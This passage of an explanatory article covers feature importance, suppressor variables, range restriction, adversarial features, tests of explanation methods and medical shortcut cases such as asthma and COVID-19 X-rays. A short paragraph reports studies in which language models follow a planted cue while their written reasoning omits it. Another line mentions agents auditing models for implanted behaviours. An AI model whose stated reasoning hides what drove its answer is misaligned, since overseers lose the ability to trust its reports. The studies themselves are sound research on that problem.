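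Conditional Shapley values account for the correlation between features but still give the suppressor a nonzero contribution. Suppose z = 1 and d = 2, so x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2. The marginal contributions are +3 for the reading and −2 for the bowl. For the conditional contributions, assume that both weights are normally distributed. Learning the bowl's weight first leaves the expected prediction at 0, while learning it after the reading lowers the prediction from 1.5 to 1. The bowl's conditional contribution is the average of these two changes, 0 and −0.5, which is −0.25.

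The bowl's share of R² also depends on the procedure. If a developer trains a separate model for each combination of features, adding the bowl raises R² by 0 in a model with no other features and by 0.5 in a model that has the reading, so its share is the average, 0.25.

This analysis covers a linear problem with two features. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that suppressors in real data are rarely completely uncorrelated with the target, and that M-plots can mislead when features interact.

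### What feature importance should mean

The results for suppressors are a defect only if importance is supposed to describe the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model from its statistical relation to the target, and argues that a feature without such a relation should not count as important. Haufe and colleagues say a method has the *statistical association property* if a nonzero importance score always indicates an association between the feature and the target. They treat this property as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

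They argue that people can draw the wrong conclusions from explanations. A radiologist may reject an accurate cancer model because it gives weight to tissue unrelated to cancer. A scientist may mistake a suppressor for a newly discovered risk factor. A doctor may try to change a suppressor in a patient, which could alter the model's output but not the patient's health. Even a nonzero weight on sex in a hiring model is ambiguous, since the model may be using it to remove sex-related differences from another feature.

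The opposing view is that an explanation should report what the model does. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that this is right for an applicant who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change. They trained a model on data from LendingClub, a lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking used marginal rather than conditional Shapley values. This is close to guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is exactly how much the prediction changes when that feature is set to its average. As with the child welfare scores, a better score would not in itself make an applicant more likely to repay.

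For scientific discovery, Chen and colleagues prefer explanations that are "true to the data". Using the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. In a model that used few genes, ranking by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because conditional values also gave importance to correlated genes that the model had left out. This property can look like an error in other settings, such as a model of five-year mortality in which conditional values gave BMI some importance even though the model did not include it.

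Conditional Shapley values are true to the data in this sense, but they do not satisfy Haufe and colleagues because they too assign importance to suppressors. Researchers also disagree about which Shapley version to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one group that recommends marginal values for almost all purposes and another that prefers conditional values for managing risk, because marginal values test the model on combinations of feature values that never occur.

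Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) use a different criterion in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, which is that a feature's importance should be zero if and only if it adds no information about the target once all the other features are known. This makes a suppressor important but not a redundant feature, however strongly the redundant feature correlates with the target. They object to Shapley values for the opposite reason to Haufe's group. In their simulation, Shapley values assigned importance to a feature that had no role in producing the target, merely because it correlated 0.6 with one that did.

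Each view suits different users. A developer deciding which features to remove needs to know what the model uses, because dropping the bowl would halve R² and a score of zero would not reveal this. A doctor or scientist looking for features related to a disease needs to know their association with the target, and also needs causal evidence before intervening. A regulator examining a hiring model needs both views to distinguish a model that treats sex as a sign of ability from one that corrects for it. Haufe and colleagues are right that no single score can serve all these purposes, but that is also a reason not to require association for every kind of importance.

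Martin and Haufe acknowledge that testing each feature's association with the target separately also overlooks features that are informative only in combination. Their alternative calculates a feature's importance as if someone had set the other features rather than observed them. In the breakfast example, this method gives carbohydrates zero importance and credits glucose for the more accurate reading. But it requires knowing which variables cause which, and that knowledge is often missing. When the relation is as simple as in the kitchen example, a developer can replace the two features with their difference, the net weight, which is both meaningful and predictive.

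### Restricted range and measurement error

The opposite mismatch occurs when a feature that users consider obviously relevant seems to predict nothing. One possible reason is that it hardly varies in the data. Suppose floor area correlates 0.5 with price across a city, but a developer trains a model on one housing estate, where the standard deviation of floor area is only 30% as large. If the relation is linear and other influences on price vary as much as elsewhere, the correlation on the estate is

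r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

where ρ is the correlation in the city and u is the ratio of the two standard deviations. With ρ = 0.5 and u = 0.3,

r = 0.15 / √(0.75 + 0.0225) = 0.17

Floor area now explains 3% of the variation in price instead of 25%, because the apartments differ so little in size. Each extra square metre still adds as much to the price as before.

This rearranges Thorndike's formula for range restriction, which estimates ρ from r. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, explain its use in admissions testing, where universities know only how well the students they admit go on to do. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 applicants to a university that admitted the top 20% based on the sum of a test score and school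 grades. The test correlated 0.57 with later success among all applicants but only 0.37 among those admitted.

Selection had also turned test scores and grades into suppressors. The two were unrelated among applicants but correlated −0.71 among admitted students, because someone with a low score needed high grades to get in. This negative correlation hid some of the predictive value of each. A model trained on admitted students could make the test look much less useful than it is for choosing among applicants.

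Measurement error also weakens correlations. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, give a formula that goes back to the psychologist Spearman in 1904. If the errors are random and independent,

observed correlation = true correlation / √[(1 + eₓ)(1 + e_y)]

where eₓ and e_y are the error variances of the feature and the target, each divided by the variance of the true values. If both ratios are 0.75, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.46. Collecting more cases only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number, whereas averaging repeated measurements of each case reduces the error itself.

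When only the feature contains error, the effect depends on the feature's *reliability*, the share of its variance that is not error. *Internal Consistency Does Not Validate an LLM-Assisted Nutrition Pipeline*, an audit of 13,073 meal records, uses the rule that a reliability of λ multiplies the coefficient by λ and the correlation by √λ. The reading in the kitchen has a reliability of 0.5, so when it was the only feature, its weight was 0.5 and its correlation 0.71. Adding the suppressor corrected for the measurement error by supplying that error as a separate feature.

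A weakened correlation is easier to miss. A study needs about 29 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but about 270 for a correlation of 0.17, according to the audit's sample-size formula.

### Redundant features and the lasso

Sometimes a feature carries signal but the model doesn't use it. The *lasso* fits linear models with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This sets many weights to exactly zero, which makes the models short and readable. If two features are almost identical, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the other. A doctor might then see waist circumference in a model and wonder why BMI has a weight of zero.

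Suppose the two features should have a total weight of 1. The penalty is the same for weights of 1 and 0 as for 0.5 and 0.5, so it doesn't favor splitting the weight between them. Once one feature is in the model, the other explains almost none of the remaining variation.

In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) proved this for a simple case. The target depends on a hidden variable and, more weakly, on an observed feature. The developer has two equally good measurements of the hidden variable, each with very little error. As the penalty decreases, the lasso very probably selects one of the two measurements, then the weaker feature, and later the other measurement. The two measurements are equally likely to be selected first, so a feature can be absent from the model by chance.

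Refitting the model on different subsamples and keeping the features selected most often can make the problem worse. Faletto and Bien simulated 200 cases with 100 features, ten of which were such measurements. Selections were divided among the ten, so each was selected less often than many weaker features, though any one of them would have been the best single choice for prediction. They recommend counting how often at least one member of the group is selected. *A Stable Lasso* (2025) notes that the lasso may even fail to distinguish an irrelevant feature from the relevant ones it closely resembles.

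Another remedy is the elastic net, which adds a penalty on squared weights. Splitting a weight of 1 equally between two similar features reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.5, so such features tend to share the weight. In the gene experiment, Chen and colleagues found that switching to an elastic net also recovered more of the true genes and took seconds, while computing conditional values had taken six hours.

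### Relations the model cannot express

A linear model can miss a curved relation, like the reported rise in psychiatric emergencies at both the full and the new moon. It also misses some effects that depend on a combination of features. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two independent coin tosses and a target that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Neither toss alone helps predict the target, but together they determine it. The best a linear model can do is predict 0.5 every time, while a small decision tree can be right every time.

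Whether a feature is useful also depends on how the developer scores errors. A feature may affect how widely the target varies without affecting its average. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts only the average, so the best such model gains nothing from that feature.

### Telling "no signal" from "no weight"

A zero weight can therefore mean that the feature carries no signal in the data or that this model doesn't use the signal. Ewald and colleagues describe two comparisons that help distinguish these cases. One is to train a model on the feature alone and see whether it beats a constant prediction. The other is to train a model with all the features, retrain it without the one in question, and see how much accuracy it loses. Both need held-out data and a flexible type of model. The original model is unsuitable because a lasso that has already dropped a feature will lose no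 accuracy without it.

The examples so far give these results, assuming ideal models and unlimited data:

| Feature | R² alone | R² lost without it | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area, in a model with number of rooms | 0.25 | 0.19 | Has a signal of its own |
| A copy of a perfect predictor, with error variance a tenth of the true variance | 0.91 | 0 | Redundant |
| Weight of the bowl | 0 | 0.50 | Suppressor |
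| One of the two coin tosses | 0 | 1 | Works only in combination |
| An unrelated random number | 0 | 0 | No signal found |

If a feature predicts well alone but removing it does not hurt the model's performance, removing the whole group of similar features will show whether the information they share matters. A suppressor and a feature that works in combination both have no value alone and some value with others, so a developer has to look at the form of the relation to tell them apart.

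Permutation importance does not reliably show whether a feature is related to the target. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, two nearly identical features had no connection with the target, yet a linear model included the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. The two parts nearly cancelled on the original data, so they barely affected predictions. Shuffling either feature broke the cancellation and raised the error, so both looked important. The documentation for *xplainfi* (2026), an R package with methods that retrain the model and methods that shuffle values, also warns that importance scores are not general measures of statistical dependence.

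A result of zero on both comparisons does not prove that the feature and the target are unrelated. The models may fit badly, or squared error may miss an effect on the target's spread. Neither comparison can detect restricted range or measurement error, because the missing signal is not in the data. Detecting these problems requires outside information, such as the feature's spread in the wider population or repeated measurements of the same cases.

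If none of these explanations fits, the users' belief may be wrong, as it seems to be for the moon and trauma admissions. Restricted range may be the cause instead, but *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* warns that correcting for it requires accurate figures for the spread among all applicants, which few of the original studies reported. Even if hiring had cut the spread of work experience to 30% of its value among applicants, a correlation with performance of 0.06 among those hired would correspond to only about 0.20 among all applicants.

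## Laboratory tests of what models learn and what explanations show

With real data, nobody knows for certain which features carry signal or which ones a model relies on. Researchers can build or alter the data themselves so that they know the right answer before they train a model or explain its predictions.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The best-known experiment of this kind came out of research on *adversarial examples*, images that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers rely on faint patterns that do correlate with the correct label, and that the attack changes those patterns. Many researchers had previously treated adversarial examples as glitches.

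Their term for a predictive feature is "useful". A useful feature is *robust* if it still correlates with the label after the worst change an attacker can make within a set limit, and *non-robust* if it doesn't. Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs. A visible feature v, such as the shape of the ears, is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A faint texture f is 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs. The classifier computes v + 20f and answers "cat" if the result is positive. For a normal photograph of a cat, the result is

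1 + 20 × 0.1 = 3

An attacker who can lower each feature by 0.2 changes it to

0.8 + 20 × (−0.1) = −1.2

The ears still look like a cat's, but the classifier now outputs "dog". The ears are a robust feature and the texture is a non-robust one.

To find out whether real images contain such patterns, the researchers trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked a new class, altered the image slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these seemingly mislabelled pictures and tested it on normal photographs with their true labels. They repeated the experiment with Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of a larger photograph collection.

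| Training images | Accuracy on normal test images, CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, same new class for all images of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the cat and dog example, the images are relabelled at random, so the ears are almost useless for predicting the new label. The texture matches the new label every time because the attacker set it that way. A classifier trained on these images therefore learns the texture, which also gives the right answer on normal photographs.

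The lowest accuracy, 43.7%, is the most striking. All dogs are relabelled "cats" and all cats "dogs", so the ears predict the new label perfectly but the wrong way round. A classifier that learned only from the ears would get every normal photograph wrong, so any correct answers must come from the texture. Fixed relabelling also answers an objection to random relabelling, which is that the attack moves the visible features slightly towards the new class (from 1 to 0.8 in the example) and a classifier could exploit that. Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up that gained a little accuracy this way, but with fixed relabelling the visible features still point to the old class.

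The patterns are therefore predictive without being meaningful. They were also predictive on held-out photographs, so they are not coincidences in the training sample. But those photographs came from the same source, so the experiment does not show that the patterns would remain predictive in a new domain.

Later work has confirmed the main result and narrowed its interpretation. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling and again got classifiers that worked on normal images. They also showed that some adversarial examples use no predictive pattern at all. They attacked one network and checked whether the altered image also changed the output of otherwise identical networks trained from different random starting points. If it did not, the attack had exploited a quirk of one network. After random flips, crops and small rotations,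 about 86% of images designed to fool only one network went back to their original class, while about 95% of ordinary adversarial images kept the false one. Very weak attacks relied on such quirks more often than strong attacks did.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how much information the faint patterns contain. They extracted robust and non-robust features from classifiers and trained networks on each set in other ways, including with a diffusion model, which learns to restore noisy images without labels. On Tiny-ImageNet, another photograph collection, training with labels on non-robust features alone gave 65% of the accuracy of full images. With the diffusion model, the figure fell to 14%. Robust features gave 88% with labels and 86% with the diffusion model. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are not "truly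 useful", which is a stricter requirement than being predictive. The patterns still predict the labels, but they seem to be tied to one kind of training in a way that visible shapes are not.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and that a network weights them heavily enough for a tiny change to matter.

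A companion experiment has replicated less well. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features used by an attack-resistant classifier, and reported that a classifier trained on them in the ordinary way also resisted attacks. When Crawford and colleagues tried this, their classifier was 2.0% accurate under a standard attack, compared with 61.6% for one trained directly to resist attacks. They found that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features, so a developer who tries to filter out senseless features may not remove them all.

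### Whether explanations find the informative pixels

Ilyas and colleagues infer that if a model relies on such patterns, no explanation can be both faithful to it and meaningful to people. Tests of explanation methods are usually easier, because the explanation only has to locate a simple, visible signal.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* used artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels. Each image was a weighted sum of three parts:

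image = λ₁ay + λ₂dρ + λ₃η

Here y is the class (−1 or 1), and a is a pattern with one blob in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. The second pattern, d, has blobs in the upper left and upper right. Its strength, ρ, is a random number unrelated to the class, and η is noise. The upper right corner is therefore a suppressor, like the bowl on the kitchen scale, and a classifier can use it to subtract d from the upper left.

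The researchers generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. At the highest strength, the classifiers were almost always right. The researchers then scored each explanation method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel receives more importance than a randomly chosen uninformative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

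LIME and two versions of permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, even when the classifiers were nearly perfect. Anchors, a method that looks for a few features sufficient to keep a prediction stable, also did badly. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output back through its layers and divides it among the inputs, scored in the middle. The best methods were Pattern, FIRM and two relatives of Pattern for neural networks, which approached a perfect score. Permutation importance and LRP gave much less importance to the lower left blob, which was pure signal, than to the upper right corner, which had no signal.

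The scoring rule somewhat favoured the winning methods, because it counts a pixel as important only if it is associated with the class, which is nearly what Pattern measures. The two network methods' maps for a single image looked almost the same as their maps for the whole data set and barely resembled the image. These methods located the signal well but did little to explain why a particular image received its prediction.

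### Informative or merely conspicuous

*Feature salience* reports an experiment on more realistic images. The researchers made three versions of a dataset of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent white watermark, so a model could use it as a shortcut. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had the watermark, so it didn't help tell them apart. The third had no watermarks. For each version, they trained 25 convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier. The table gives the networks' AUROC, which here is the probability that a network ranks a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat.

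| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the top row had clearly learned the shortcut, because they did much worse once it stopped working. If explanations reflect what a model has learned, they should assign the watermark far more importance for these networks than for those in the middle row.

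The explanations gave the watermark almost the same importance whether it had been a shortcut in training or uninformative. The researchers applied five methods (integrated gradients, a version of SHAP, two versions of LRP and the older deconvolution method) and divided the average importance of the watermarked pixels by the average for the whole image. For watermarked dogs, integrated gradients gave a ratio of 1.80 when the watermark had been a shortcut and 1.64 when it had been uninformative. The ratio was highest, at 2.31, for networks trained without watermarks. An edge-detection filter, which does not use a network, gave 1.58.

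Across the five methods, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or uninformative in training explained 2% or 3%. The effect of training was statistically significant, but far too small for anyone to recognise a shortcut from a single image.

Reversing the brightness scale, so that 1 stood for black instead of white, left the pictures and the networks' accuracy essentially unchanged. But adding the watermark now lowered the importance that SHAP and one version of LRP gave to the area it covered. SHAP's result is probably due to its baseline, which was zero for every pixel. White pixels are far from that baseline and get large contributions when zero means black, but they get almost none when zero means white.

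The researchers found a similar pattern with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, using brightness as the shortcut. They darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. The resulting networks had an AUROC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when brightness no longer depended on the class. All of the five methods except deconvolution gave brightness more importance in bright images than in dark ones, whatever the network had learned.

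Some of the importance given to watermarks may be justified. Networks trained without watermarks dropped from 0.90 to 0.85 when tested on images that had them, so an unfamiliar watermark affected their output, and a faithful explanation should reflect that. This argument is weaker for the comparison between the other two groups. One depended on the watermark and lost accuracy without it, while the other performed equally well on all three test sets. The study used one type of network and the methods' default settings, so other combinations might do better.

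### Finding a shortcut nobody has mentioned

The researchers in these experiments knew which spurious signal to look for, but a developer checking a real model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the developer's situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class. To test whether a classifier relied on the signal, they added it to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. They called the classifier "spurious" if more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with the signal, and "normal" if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

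Four methods that highlight pixels could locate a visible tag, but they also highlighted it when the classifier ignored it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal map showing only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog photographs, the similarity was 0.71 to 0.88 for spurious classifiers and 0.73 to 0.81 for normal ones. With the simplest method, the normal classifier looked more dependent on the tag than the spurious one. The difference was clearer for hand X-rays, where similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for spurious classifiers and 0.46 to 0.61 for normal ones. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

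Hand X-rays without the tag offered little help. For three of the methods, maps from spurious and normal classifiers differed on these images, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. But the maps had no tag to highlight, and a developer with a single classifier has no normal one to compare it with.

The researchers also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and asked how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told only some participants that there might be spurious signals. Participants saw predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad, which highlights pixels; TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses; or a list of the most influential training images. The table shows the median ratings.

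| Explanation | Not told, normal classifier | Not told, spurious classifier | Told, normal classifier | Told, spurious classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people who had not been warned never clearly rejected a spurious classifier, and that people who had been warned did so only with TCAV. The median ratings are slightly more favourable to explanations than the paper's title suggests. Among people who had not been warned, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating of the spurious classifier from 4 to 3 and left the normal one at 4. This shows some hesitation, but a rating in the middle of the scale is unlikely to stop a hospital from using a defective model. Influential images did not help people distinguish the two classifiers.

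In a reply published within the year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown spurious correlations, and proposed a score for directly comparing different kinds of explanation. Such a score can show that an explanation contains evidence of a shortcut, but not whether a person would notice it.

### Planted shortcuts in text and sound

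In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied the same approach to text. They planted words that revealed the label and checked whether explanation methods ranked those words highest. They tested two kinds of text classifier, one of them BERT, an early language model. Some of the most popular versions of the explanation methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT.

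Newer systems try to find shortcuts without a person having to guess them first. *UNMASK* (2026) gives a language model batches of training texts without their labels and has it propose surface patterns that recur but are not logically necessary for the task. Each proposal includes a rule that a computer can evaluate as true or false for any text. The system then edits texts to check whether a pattern affects the classifier. It can find a shortcut only if the language model proposes it.

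*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a procedure that looks for themes recurring across many explanations. The researchers planted five spurious correlations, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The procedure clearly identified three of these. For the other, it reported a continuous sound when the real cue was wind. It raised no false alarms, a better record than the pixel-highlighting methods had with tags, but five cases are a small test.

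Language models can also write out their reasoning, and users may take this as an explanation. In a common test, researchers add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model follows the cue, they check whether its written reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) reports that the outcome depends on where and how the cue is delivered. Earlier tests had mostly put it in the user's message. Researchers also disagree about what it means when the reasoning omits the cue. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such reasoning can still be faithful.

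*Sparse autoencoders* split a network's internal activity into many components, each meant to represent something recognisable. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), they have shown promise for simple spurious features when data are scarce or corrupted, but often fail on data unlike those used in training. No experiment like the one with 200 participants seems to exist yet for language models.

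### From planted signals to real data

A method's failure in a laboratory test is better evidence of how it will perform in practice than a success is. If a method cannot find the signal in a linear problem with 64 pixels, there is little reason to trust it with a hospital scan. A success may only mean that the planted signal was easy to see. *Feature salience* raises this concern about tests that insert bright artificial lesions into medical images, because a method that just highlights bright areas would pass.

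Real shortcuts also tend to be weaker and more numerous than planted ones, and mixed up with genuine signs of disease. Adebayo and colleagues, for example, describe a planted tag that appears on the X-rays of every child below puberty. Auditors in the laboratory may also know that there is something to find. In *AuditBench* (2026), AI agents search language models for implanted behaviours, and one set of instructions includes a statement that such a behaviour exists. A developer checking an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has to decide when to stop looking.

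Even when an explanation correctly shows which feature a model relies on, the user can judge whether the correlation will last only with knowledge from outside the model. The explanation could highlight a brain abnormality that predicts a disease in any hospital, or a photographer's watermark that predicts dogs only as long as that photographer prefers to photograph dogs.

A highlighted feature gives users a reason to investigate a model but not yet to reject it, since the networks trained with watermarks on half of each class were accurate on every test set. Trusting a bad model is at least as serious an error as rejecting a good one. A sensible-looking explanation can hide a model's reliance on a blurred background, or on a tag that happens to be missing from the images shown, and may even make a bad model more persuasive. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory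 Predictive Models* (2026) reports an online experiment that varied how much "junk" explanations contained, meaning material that can raise trust without justifying it. The experiment found that this material led to unjustified support for highly discriminatory models.

A developer who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can test this more directly by adding the tag to other images and counting how many predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to classify their models. A developer who doesn't suspect a particular feature can test the model on data from another source. The scores of the cat and dog networks that had learned the watermark fell from 0.92 to 0.86 on photographs without it. Such a drop reveals a problem without any explanation of the model's predictions, but it doesn't show what the problem is.

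## Documented cases in medical and language models

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one data set, their AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients who died above survivors, was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the project rejected the networks anyway because a less accurate method, whose rules people could read, had produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

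Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia patients. But when the researchers asked doctors about the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death, they thought the pattern was probably real, Caruana recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with a history of asthma often seek care sooner.

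An invented set of 11,000 patients shows how treatment can reverse the sign.

| Deaths (invented data) | Intensive care | Ordinary care | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 45 of 900 (5%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 65 of 1,000 (6.5%) |
| No asthma | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 1,080 of 9,000 (12%) | 1,110 of 10,000 (11.1%) |

Asthma makes death more likely under either kind of care, but 90% of patients with asthma get intensive care, compared with only 10% of the others. A linear model with asthma as its only feature would predict a risk of death 4.6 percentage points lower for patients with asthma than for those without it. This is another example of Simpson's paradox, with treatment as the grouping variable instead of university department.

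The negative sign is correct if the aim is to predict deaths under existing care. A patient with asthma has a 6.5% risk, and data from new patients at the same hospital would confirm it. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the pneumonia model is a good model for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

Suppose the hospital in the example tried to save on intensive care by giving all 1,000 patients with asthma ordinary care, because their predicted risk was low. At a death rate of 20%, 200 of them would die instead of 65. The number might be higher, since doctors had probably given ordinary care only to the mildest cases. The low predicted risk depended on the intensive care that the hospital then withdrew. A model trained on the new outcomes, including those deaths, would give asthma a positive sign.

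The pneumonia data had no feature for treatment. Adding one would also make the sign positive, and the hospital could then compare a patient's predicted risk under each kind of care. That comparison is reliable only if the data include all the other factors that led doctors to choose intensive care. An experiment that assigned care at random would avoid this requirement, but Caruana considers it unethical to collect such data for asthma.

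The researchers knew several ways to correct how the networks handled asthma. They were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for instance, might also get more intensive treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned a negative weight for asthma, but the researchers could change that weight by hand.

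Their worry was reasonable. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate but still readable model on 14,199 patients from the project, about 11% of whom had died. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not recognised as a problem. The researchers suspected that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

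The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, probably because doctors seldom order the test for people who look healthy. A missing value can be informative, as the missing birth dates were in the child welfare model, but its meaning depends on why it is missing. If a hospital stopped ordering the test to save money, the model would predict a lower risk for its sickest patients too.

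### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups published neural networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and found that they did very well on held-out images from their original sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Performance here presumably means the part of the AUROC above 0.5, the score for guessing, so a network that scored 0.96 on images from its original sources would score 0.73 on images from other hospitals.

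The problem was that researchers had taken the positive and negative images from different sources. The 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the roughly 112,000 negative X-rays came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, including the style of the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, therefore predicted the disease. The held-out images came from the same two sources, so they had the same differences.

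DeGrave and colleagues used maps of influential pixels to find out what the networks relied on. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the side markers, arrows, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. Maps like these can mislead, as the watermark experiments showed, so the researchers also swapped the side markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about one million for the patient without the disease and fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient with it. At most four of 1,000 swaps of random patches had as large an effect.

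In another test, the researchers moved one patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where shoulders tended to be in the positive X-rays. This raised the model's predicted odds of a positive result about 700-fold. Each of these figures comes from only one or two images, so they show that a marker or a patient's position can dominate a prediction, but not how often this happens.

The researchers also tested other explanations for the loss of performance. Simpler models lost as much performance. Another possibility was that images in scientific papers show more obvious disease than ordinary hospital images. The loss remained when the researchers repeated the outside test and counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

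Networks trained on a second data set also did well on held-out images and poorly on the first data set. The second data set had seemed safer because all its images came from one region of Spain and one research team had published them. But its negative images came from one hospital and its positive images from several, in a different period, and those differences may have been enough for the networks to tell the two groups apart.

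Some of the performance that the networks kept at outside hospitals also came from shortcuts. A network can recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from any hospital, as well as whether the beam entered from the front or the back. If COVID-19 is more common among men at both the training and outside hospitals, a network that uses sex to predict the disease will have some success at both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from the disease itself. A test in one new domain can therefore miss a shortcut that also works there.

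If a hospital uses one style of marker on all its X-rays, that marker would push every patient's prediction in the same direction. In an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave warned that such a failure could lead doctors to the wrong diagnosis and treatment. But he thought clinical use of the models was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests. Several hospitals had installed at least one of the models, possibly only for research. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise that each hospital contribute both positive and negative images. A hospital's markers would then be much less predictive of who has the disease.

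### Knee X-rays, beer and beans

Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital network in New Hampshire, trained models to predict two things that a knee X-ray shouldn't reveal: whether a patient avoids beer and whether a patient avoids refried beans. Hill and colleagues published the study in December 2024, and Witherspoon (2025) describes it in *Beer, beans, and medicine*. It used more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 people from five clinical sites, along with those people's reports of their diets. The AUROC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

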